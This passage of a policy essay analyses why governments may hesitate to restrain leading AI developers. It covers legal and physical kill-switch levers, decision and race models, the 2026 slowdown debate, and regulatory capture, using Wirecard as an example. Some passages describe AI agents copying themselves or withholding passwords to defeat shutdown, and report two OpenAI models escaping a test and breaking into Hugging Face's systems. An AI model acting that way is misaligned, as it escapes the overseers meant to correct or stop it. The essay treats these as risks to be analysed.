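# Why a Government Might Not Act Against Its Own Leading AI Developer

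## What a government can do to an AI developer, and what counts as reluctance

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American examples, and China has several. Researchers and some of the developers themselves have warned that such models could help people carry out serious attacks. They have also warned of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A government that believed a domestic company's models posed these dangers would have ways to stop the company. It might still choose not to, because the same company may give the country an advantage over rival states, contribute a substantial part of its economic growth and have supporters in its legislature.

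Most public discussion concerns the means of stopping an AI system. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* distinguishes whether the off button would work from whether anyone would press it, two questions that people tend to conflate. It gives OpenAI's nonprofit board as a cautionary example. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within a week, under pressure from staff and investors. It had the formal power to dismiss him but found that it could not accept the consequences.

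### The physical levers

A government can use physical levers to stop an AI developer, by cutting off its access to chips, electricity, data centres or network connections. It can also use export licences and cloud contracts.

Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips. A small number of factories make virtually all of the best ones. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips may be exported. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, and it has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Export law governs what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so it has little effect on chips that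 an American company runs at home for American customers. To control those, the president would need something like the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government direct industrial supply. An analysis in Lawfare casts doubt on whether the act's text allows officials to make a company supply a product it does not already make, which would matter if they ordered a developer to build a safer version of its model.

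Cutting off electricity may be a government's weakest option against an AI developer, although it looks like the simplest. Utilities can disconnect large customers, but legislators wrote those powers for electricity shortages. Utility Dive reports that Texas Senate Bill 6 lets utilities disconnect new loads of 75 megawatts or more when the grid runs short, and requires those customers to install shutoff equipment. The equipment could also shut off a data centre that housed a dangerous AI system, but the law gives no grounds for using it that way. Federal emergency orders do even less. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection (PJM) Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) allowed PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to have data centres run their backup generators as a last resort in an electricity emergency. The department issued a similar order in September. Such orders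 reduce demand on the grid without shutting down the computers.

Local authorities have a say over whether a data centre is built, and many jurisdictions already have moratoria on construction, according to Korolov (2026) in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*. A moratorium does not affect a model running in an existing data centre, though. Private companies control cloud contracts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that the few largest cloud providers may become regulators of a kind, since a developer that loses its host has nowhere to run its models. Network connections pass through many separate firms, and an order would have to reach every one of them.

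China has taken more such actions. Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz note that Beijing has stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers and ordered Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up, to be undone.

### Four reasons for doing nothing

A government that has grounds to think a developer dangerous may do nothing simply because it lacks the legal authority to act. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews US statutes and concludes that a full regime of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation. Officials have even less authority over electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. If the companies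 involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In late November its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, was still seeking a vote before the end of the session (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

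Lack of legal authority constrains a government less than it appears to. Colgan and colleagues allow that officials might quickly disregard the legal difficulties in a civilisational emergency. A legislature can also create a power that the government lacks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in September, with President Trump opposed to regulation. If a law is missing because politicians preferred not to write it, the legal gap is a result of their earlier reluctance.

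A government may also lack the practical ability to act, which no vote can supply at short notice. Strong AI systems run across many machines, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) observes that there is no single plug to pull. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses, from detection by the developer to disconnection from the grid, and list what could defeat each. An AI agent may hold passwords that no human knows about. Copies may already run on machines outside the developer's control. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connection. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, an observer cannot judge a government's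 political will from its inaction.

Officials may also have the authority and the means to act, but conclude in good faith that acting would not reduce the danger, or would increase it. Two lawyers, Bambauer and Nguyen (2026), take this view of compulsory kill switches in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. Rozenshtein gives a more modest example, in which a ban on foreign nationals' access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) could lock out some of the researchers the developer needs to repair it. This is a reasoned judgement against acting, and it may be right.

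Reluctance proper covers the remaining cases, in which officials could act and believe that acting would reduce the danger, but hold back because of what the developer is worth to them in rivalry with other states, in economic growth or in politics. China is a fairly clear example because nobody there doubts the state's authority over its companies. The Cairo Review describes Beijing's problem as how to use its power without destroying the private initiative that made its leading developers useful. Such reluctance need not be foolish or corrupt, because the losses from acting may be real and large.

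A reasoned judgement not to act and reluctance look the same from outside, because both produce inaction and a reluctant government has every incentive to call itself prudent. The evidence that would settle the matter is often secret or disputed. Some arguments also belong to both categories. An official who argues that stopping a domestic company would hand the lead to a less careful foreign one is making a claim about both safety and national advantage, and may not know which of the two persuades them more. Consistency is a partial test. If a government acts on a certain level of danger when a company is out of favour, but finds reasons not to act when a favoured company presents the same danger, its decision depends on something other than the danger.

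### One company or the whole frontier

A single-company action stops or restricts one developer, or one model, while its domestic competitors carry on. One example is the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. A frontier-wide action slows or stops all of a country's leading developers at once. Barnett says a thorough version would involve a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing, the gathering of AI chips into monitored data centres, limits on research that would help developers get round the ban, and inspections to assure rival states that everyone is complying. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

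A government's readiness to punish one AI developer is poor evidence that it would restrain all of them. When a government stops one company, customers move to its competitors and the country loses little of its capability. The action may also do little for safety, since stopping one company averts little danger if three others have the same dangerous ability or will have it within months. Action against all frontier developers addresses the danger whichever company it comes from, but because it covers every company, it also puts at risk the whole national effort and the country's position against its rivals.

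### Who decides

"The government" means several bodies that want different things. A head of government is held responsible for economic growth and the country's standing abroad. An agency has a narrower task and may also be the developer's customer. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Legislators answer to districts, some of which host data centres while others have successfully opposed them. Judges later rule on whether the others acted within the law.

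These bodies already work against one another over electricity and land, so one part of the state may try to act while another blocks it. In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act on grid and energy infrastructure. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) contrasts these with the political limits on building power for data centres. Meanwhile, towns and counties were banning data centres, and developers have begun to sue them, claiming among other things that local officials exceeded their authority (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions*).

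The authority to stop a model is even less clear. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the kill-switch proposals leave open who would give the order, what exactly it would turn off and when it would be justified. When nobody is clearly responsible for a decision, each government body can wait for another to make it, and the government can look reluctant even if no single official is.

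### A decision rule

A simple rule puts these considerations in one place. A government that weighs expected benefit against cost should act when

p × H × e > R + E + P

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm if it is, and e is the share of that harm which acting would avert. On the other side, R is the cost in rivalry with other states, E the cost to the economy and P the political cost to those who decide. A reasoned judgement against acting rests on the left side: officials think that p is small, or that e is near zero or even negative because the remedy would do damage of its own. Reluctance comes from the right side.

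Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that H is 2,000, e is 0.6 and the three costs total 65. If officials put the probability at 5%, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 2,000 × 0.6 = 60, which is below 65, so they do not act. At 10%, the expected benefit is 120, so they do. The break-even probability is about 5.4%. Two honest officials could easily disagree by enough to fall on opposite sides of it, and an official who dreads the costs could make unwillingness look like a finding about risk just by lowering an estimate from 6% to 5%.

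The rule also shows why a government might act against one company but not the whole industry. Suppose the figures above describe frontier-wide action, and that stopping a single developer would avert only a tenth of the harm at a cost of 8. At a probability of 5%, stopping the single developer passes because its expected benefit is 10, which exceeds its cost. Frontier-wide action would avert more harm, but it still fails because its expected benefit is 60 and its cost is 65.

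The rule oversimplifies by treating the state as a single decision-maker and adding together losses that fall on different people. A minister may give P a lot of weight and H very little if the harm would come after the next election. The rule also describes only one moment, and the choice could be different a month later.

### Why delay can defeat action

It will often not be the same, because e tends to shrink. With p at 10% and costs at 65, acting is worthwhile only while e stays above 0.325. If e starts at 0.6 and falls by a tenth each month, it drops below that level in the sixth month, and acting is no longer worthwhile even though the danger is just as likely. Waiting also brings information. If new evidence doubled p to 20%, acting would remain worthwhile until e fell to about 0.16. A government that waits therefore risks losing its ability to act effectively before it learns enough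 to justify acting.

Better training methods weaken them. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is very wide, but even the low end matters. At the low rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 11,000 two years later; at the high rate, it would take fewer than 30. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips, but they could not realistically find every room with 30.

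The other problem is that a model can spread. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few chips, and the largest openly published models come to roughly a terabyte of data, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can prove that every copy is gone. An AI agent that copies itself could shorten the time available to act from years to hours. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) points out that an agent might copy itself while officials were still seeking a court order. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere before anyone can detect it and order the shutoff.

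Barnett argues that a government that accepts all this but plans to act at the last safe moment could not identify that moment, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or, before a developer trains a model, what it will be able to do.

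## Rivalry between states and the cost of stopping alone

Even a government that could identify the last safe moment to act might let it pass for fear of falling behind a rival state that was still developing AI. The decision rule represents this fear as R, the cost in rivalry with other states. In September 2026, American officials gave it as their main reason for refusing to slow AI development. Scholars of international relations had debated the same fear for decades, mostly over trade and arms control, and had worked out when it should keep a state from cooperating.

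### Why states compare their gains

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another, so each has to look after its own safety. When two states could both gain from cooperating, an insecure one asks "Who will gain more?", because its partner might later use the larger share to harm it. A state that worries about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival, may turn down a deal that would leave it better off.

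Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

In the formula U = V − k(W − V), U is how much a state values an outcome, V is its own payoff, W is its rival's payoff and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint slowdown in AI were worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China, which would also gain time to catch up. The United States would value the deal at 10 if k were 0, at 4 if k were 1 and at −2 if k were 2. If k were above about 1.7, it would refuse the deal even though the deal would make it safer.

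Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and those of others, to be higher between long-term adversaries than between allies, higher in security than in economic matters, and higher when a state can easily convert its gains into other kinds of power. Relations between the United States and China over AI meet all three conditions.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the effect depends on how many states there are. If there are only two and each cares only about being ahead, whatever one gains the other loses, so they have nothing to agree on. With many states, two that cooperate both move ahead of everyone who stays out, and a state that refuses a good deal to hold one partner back falls behind all the others. This is little reassurance about frontier AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, which is close to the two-state case.

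In 1991, Robert Powell asked why a state should care if another gains more from a deal. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but they can use force. If attacking would do the attacker little harm, the state that gains more can use its advantage to attack the other, so the other is right to refuse the deal. If fighting would be too damaging, neither state can use the advantage to attack, and unequal gains no longer prevent cooperation.

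Whether a lead in AI could become military power is disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this passage and objects that somebody still has to source the minerals, build the factories and train the units. A country might have the best model and still lack the industry to use it. The objection is persuasive about drones but weaker about cyberattacks, which need no factories. A state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would be very dangerous to attack, however poor its AI, so on Powell's reasoning much depends on whether AI could disable an opponent's nuclear forces.

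### When halting alone is worthwhile

Suppose a state must decide whether to halt its own frontier projects while a rival continues. Let c be the probability of catastrophe if the state continues, q the probability of catastrophe if it halts, and w its chance of winning the race if it continues and no catastrophe occurs. W, redefined here, is the value of winning, L is the value of losing, and D is the value of catastrophe.

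The expected value of continuing is cD + (1 − c)[wW + (1 − w)L]. A state that halts leaves the race to its rival, so the expected value of halting is qD + (1 − q)L. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms shows that halting is better when

(c − q)(L − D) > (1 − c)w(W − L)

The left side is the risk of catastrophe that halting removes, multiplied by how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. The right side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and winning, multiplied by how much better victory is than defeat.

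Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −1,000. If the state continues, it has a 70% chance of winning, provided there is no disaster. If it halts, the rival's project still carries a 10% risk of disaster. Halting is then better when c, the risk of disaster if the state continues, exceeds about 15.9%. If losing is worth −100 instead, the threshold rises to about 22.1%.

| Assumptions | Halting alone is better if c exceeds |
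|---|---|
| Base case: W = 100, L = 0, D = −1,000, w = 0.7, q = 10% | 15.9% |
| Losing is bad: L = −100 | 22.1% |
| Losing is half as bad as disaster: L = −500 | 51.1% |
| The rival is more dangerous: q = 15% | 20.6% |
| The state is further ahead: w = 0.9 | 17.4% |
| The state is behind: w = 0.3 | 12.6% |

The danger that a government should accept depends heavily on L, the value placed on losing. It more than triples across the first three rows of the table, although the technology stays the same. Officials who talk about AI as a race are usually making claims about L. In June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The comparison in the title comes from Brian Mast,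 who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If losing were as bad as disaster, no level of risk short of certainty would justify halting alone.

Such claims may be true, since a state could suffer badly under a hostile power with much stronger AI. But they need their own evidence, and a politician can raise the threshold just by describing defeat as worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy came to focus on defeat around 2021 and 2022, when officials shifted from worrying about misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying that China might reach human-level AI first and gain unspecified advantages.

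Arguments about the AI race also tend to leave out how much danger would remain if one state halted alone. Halting alone is worthwhile only if it removes enough of the danger, and a reckless rival leaves most of it in place. Amodei makes this kind of claim when he writes that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. But a follower that learns from the leader's methods and models may slow down when the leader does, in which case halting alone would leave less danger than it first appears.

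The formula describes action affecting all frontier developers. Stopping one company leaves w almost unchanged, so rivalry between states explains a government's reluctance to slow the whole industry much better than its reluctance to punish a single developer.

### If the rival might halt too

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the position of AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. People often describe states in the same way, but whether the description fits depends on how dangerous the technology is.

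This example uses the base case again, with two more assumptions. A joint halt is worth 50 to each state and carries no risk of catastrophe. A state that continues after its rival halts is sure to win unless its own project causes a catastrophe, which happens with the same probability c. If c is below about 4.5%, a state does best to continue whatever its rival does. If c is above 15.9%, it does best to halt even if its rival continues. Between those figures, it does best to do what its rival does. Game theorists call this middle case an assurance game, because each state would stop if it were sure that the other would.

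An assurance game is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because the two sides need only reliable information about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty for breaking the agreement. A government that thinks the danger is moderate therefore has a reason to find out whether its rival would stop, even if it has no reason to stop first.

### Races in which safety costs speed

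Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the effect of competition on caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win safely itself. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

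Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. The follower will do this if it prefers its own riskier victory to the leader's safer one, which is the case when the leader's safety level exceeds Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

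Adding more teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, giving teams more information can too. In the model, teams that know one another's capabilities cut more corners than teams that know nothing, because they can see how much caution would put them behind. The model is a poor argument for secrecy, though, because it leaves out agreements, which would be impossible without such information. It also assumes that the leader will use its whole lead for safety, which a real government or company might not do.

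Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival approaching a decisive advantage in such a race would sabotage the rival's project, first by covertly hacking it to spoil training and, if that failed, by attacking its power supplies or data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If they are right, continuing the race is worth less than it seems, because a state may lose its data centres before it wins. In the table, cutting the chance of winning from 70% to 30% lowers the threshold for halting from 15.9% to 12.6%, even without counting the damage from a war.

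A rival's threat to stop a project works only if the rival can tell how far the project has advanced and will risk retaliation. Nobody has tested either condition. A rival could also act at the wrong time or attack a different target, so a race may bring about the conflict that its supporters hope to win by being ahead. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

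### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the American government had to say whether it would slow all frontier AI development, because the companies raised the question. In June Anthropic proposed a mechanism for developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). On 28 July employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 of them signed. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Two OpenAI models had recently escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

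The employees asked the United States to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down if it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their reasoning, which is that no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios reported that one signatory at OpenAI, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

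The requests became more urgent in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of agents might do within 6 to 12 months.

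Amodei's plan has three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support.

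Governments usually have to overcome a company's resistance before they restrain it. Here the heads of the companies that build most American frontier models were asking for restraint, so the government could not blame its refusal on their opposition. Other parts of the industry objected. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

### The refusal and the case for it

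President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not come about. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would itself help with the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them.

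Others in Washington made the case with less contempt for the warnings. Bessent had said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some safety measures but said losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

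Their argument is serious because nobody had a proven way to check whether China had slowed down, and a government that stopped on trust would alone suffer the consequences if that trust proved mistaken. Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and Bauschard reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow only by as much as they are ahead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. By December, Amodei would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The administration and Amodei, its best-known critic in the industry, therefore agree that the United States should not stop alone. They disagree about whether it can slow down safely and how hard to try for an agreement.

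The administration also had a bargaining argument for keeping the American lead. In May, during an earlier summit in Beijing, Bessent said that this lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he was right, slowing down before a deal would give up the lead that made a deal possible.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that companies frightened by their own models were free to slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected them of seeking rules that would burden newer competitors, and pointed out that they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be right about their motives, but a self-interested company can still be right about the danger. His remedy also works only if one company can remove the danger by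 itself. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, as Nolan's sources point out.

Trump's own refusal is harder to classify as reluctance, because he denied that the danger was real. In the decision rule's terms, he put p near zero and R very high. If he meant it, his refusal was a judgement about risk, right or wrong, and rivalry only reinforced it. His administration's conduct suggests that disbelief was only part of his reason. Over the summer it had suspended two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's because of what they could do in cyberattacks, so it took some dangers seriously when acting on them left the national effort intact. Bessent and Johnson are clearer examples of reluctance, because they cited competition with China as their reason for limiting action and did not dismiss the danger.

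### What the two presidents agreed

The claim that China would not pause remained untested. Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries' AI. Chinese statements do not settle the question. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered Amodei's essay by saying that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering" would disrupt global governance. A senior Chinese security official had just accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold others back, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and neither contained an offer to slow down.

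Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September gave Trump an opportunity to test whether China was willing, as the Center for American Progress had urged the administration to do. Some legislators hoped for a breakthrough, but none came, and Trump said afterwards, "We didn't spend that much time talking about it." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, describes the White House's announcement that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and Amodei later welcomed it, but it does not limit what either country builds.

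Trump then gave a reason for avoiding closer cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Unlike Bessent's objection, which would disappear if China agreed to a pause that the United States could verify, as in an assurance game, this one would remain, because a leader who wants above all to stay ahead would not want an agreement that binds both sides.

### Whether a lead makes a pause cheaper

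Trump treated America's lead as a reason to keep going, while Amodei treats it as spare time that the country can use to work on safety. Each view assumes a different kind of pause. If a pause means leaving the race, a state with a better chance of winning gives up more by pausing. In the table, raising that chance from 70% to 90% moves the threshold from 15.9% to 17.4%. But if a pause is short and the state can resume afterwards, a large lead reduces what the state loses by pausing.

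Suppose a short pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 14%, with the base values for winning, losing and disaster unchanged. For a state far ahead, the pause might reduce the chance of winning from 90% to 85%. The expected value rises from −73.5 to −66.9, so the state should pause. For a state only slightly ahead, the same pause might cut the chance of winning from 55% to 35%. The expected value falls from about −103 to −110, so the state should carry on.

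Much then depends on the size of the lead. In April Bessent put it at three to six months, according to the Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. By September Trump was calling it "a lot". Amodei writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so a lead of a few months would give him less time than he wants.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI systems take over more of the research, progress depends more on computing power, so a country with more of it could slow down and still recover its speed later. On this view, slowing down might set the United States back little or not at all overall.

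Parrack considers the possibility that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four American developers shared nine units of computing power equally and a single Chinese project had one unit, each American developer would have an advantage of only 2.25 to one. That advantage would be smaller still once the American companies had set aside computing power to serve their customers. It would also shrink if export controls on chips failed, another objection that Parrack takes up.

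Amodei wants to strengthen those controls so that America's lead grows over the next three to five years. A larger lead would give the United States more room to slow down alone, but it could also make a joint slowdown harder to reach, because China would have to accept an agreement that left it further behind. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert who finds it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. In Grieco's formula, China would face a wider gap, and a hostile campaign to widen it would probably also make China more sensitive to it (a higher k).

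## National champions and the regulators who protect them

Rivalry with another state gives a government little reason to spare any particular company if other domestic companies can continue the work. Yet governments have protected individual companies for years, sometimes despite strong evidence of wrongdoing or danger. They are most likely to protect a national champion, a company whose success the government treats as a national goal.

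### How champion status weakens enforcement

A government's protection of a national champion usually starts when ministers publicly hold the company up as proof that the country can compete. From then on, its failure would embarrass them too. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal describe the argument that the United States depends on its leading AI companies to stay ahead of China, so any regulation or antitrust case that restrains them helps China win. They reject this argument, partly because they think relying on dominant companies is itself a risk to national security. But an official who accepts it will find it hard to treat a safety complaint against one of those companies as an ordinary enforcement matter.

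The government may also come to depend on the company's product. A ministry that uses it every day cannot punish the company without disrupting its own work. The Pentagon's use of Anthropic's Claude later raised this problem. If the state owns shares in the company, it also stands to lose money.

A regulator's dependence on the company for information is harder to notice. Few people outside a company understand a new technology as well as the engineers who built it, so the regulator asks those engineers what could go wrong and how likely it is. The company can influence the answer without lying, by choosing which tests to run and which results to pass on.

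Officials may come to regard criticism of a national champion as an attack on the country, especially if the critics are foreign or would profit from the company's fall. They then investigate the critics' motives before the claims.

A regulator can protect a national champion without any change in the law. Jakubeit (2021), in *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin*, distinguishes regulation, or writing rules, from supervision, or enforcing them. Members of the European Union share most of their financial rules, but national authorities enforce most of them. Jakubeit argues that these authorities have an incentive to be lenient with domestic companies that compete with foreign ones, particularly if their own government can influence them, and calls the result a home-country bias. European governments had already moved supervision of the largest banks to the European Central Bank after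 the debt crisis that began in 2009, partly because national supervisors had been protecting their champions.

Champion status affects both sides of the decision rule. The government stands to lose more by acting, and p, the estimated probability that the danger is real, falls because the estimate comes from the company and officials discount the company's critics. An official can therefore sincerely report that the risk is too low to justify action, even though the company's importance has shaped the estimate.

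### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, reported that its annual profit rose from €82.7 million in 2013 to €347.4 million in 2018. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading companies, and for a time it was worth more than Deutsche Bank. Germany had few large technology companies, and the press treated Wirecard as a star.

The Financial Times had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In early 2019 it reported allegations that staff in Singapore had forged contracts, and the share price fell sharply. In February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded with a two-month ban on new short positions (bets that the share price would fall) in Wirecard. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against short-sellers and Financial Times journalists, whom it suspected of manipulating the market.

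BaFin had received a warning about the ban. According to a legal update from SdK (2021), a German shareholders' association, members of parliament repeatedly accused BaFin's leaders of ignoring the doubts of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. They also said that BaFin had kept those doubts from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) when asking it to approve the ban. BaFin officials testified that they had seen a first chance to stop a short-selling attack in advance, instead of looking for the culprits afterwards. A BaFin spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2021) that the regulator had access to more trading data than its report contained, but she declined to say what had prompted its complaint to prosecutors.

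Besides restricting trading, the ban lent credibility to Wirecard's claim that it was the victim of manipulation, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Journal. Investors who trusted the regulator had a reason to keep their shares.

In early 2019 BaFin asked the private panel that checked German companies' financial reports to examine Wirecard's half-year figures, but the two bodies did not extend the examination to the business at the centre of the allegations until October. In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, announced that €1.9 billion was missing, about a quarter of the balance sheet. The company filed for insolvency on 25 June, the first DAX member to do so. Jakubeit, writing before any court had ruled, concluded that Wirecard had probably made no real profit since at least 2015.

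Later inquiries disagreed about how far politics was to blame. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that BaFin had reported to the Finance Ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before acting, that the ministry could have influenced its decisions. The review found no concrete evidence that the ministry had done so, but it did find many ordinary failures. BaFin and the panel misunderstood each other's role in cases of fraud, BaFin's accounting team did not know about relevant press articles, and some members of its market abuse team had traded in Wirecard securities. Giegold, then a Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the review left out the two actions by BaFin that most favoured the company, the short-selling ban and the complaint against the journalists.

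The German parliament's inquiry reported in June 2021 that the Finance Ministry had failed to detect the fraud, according to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021). In a separate report, opposition members blamed a "siege mentality" towards foreigners and "the longing for a digital national champion", according to Bloomberg (2021). They had a motive to blame the government, since the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor. DW's *Wirecard* (2021) reports that they also called Chancellor Angela Merkel naive. She had faced questions about lobbying for Wirecard on a visit to China in 2019.

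Incompetence could explain why BaFin missed the fraud, but it does not easily explain why BaFin acted against the people who had found it. BaFin probably believed that Wirecard was under attack. That fits Jakubeit's explanation, in which officials give a domestic company the benefit of the doubt and refuse it to foreign critics, without knowingly sheltering a fraud.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

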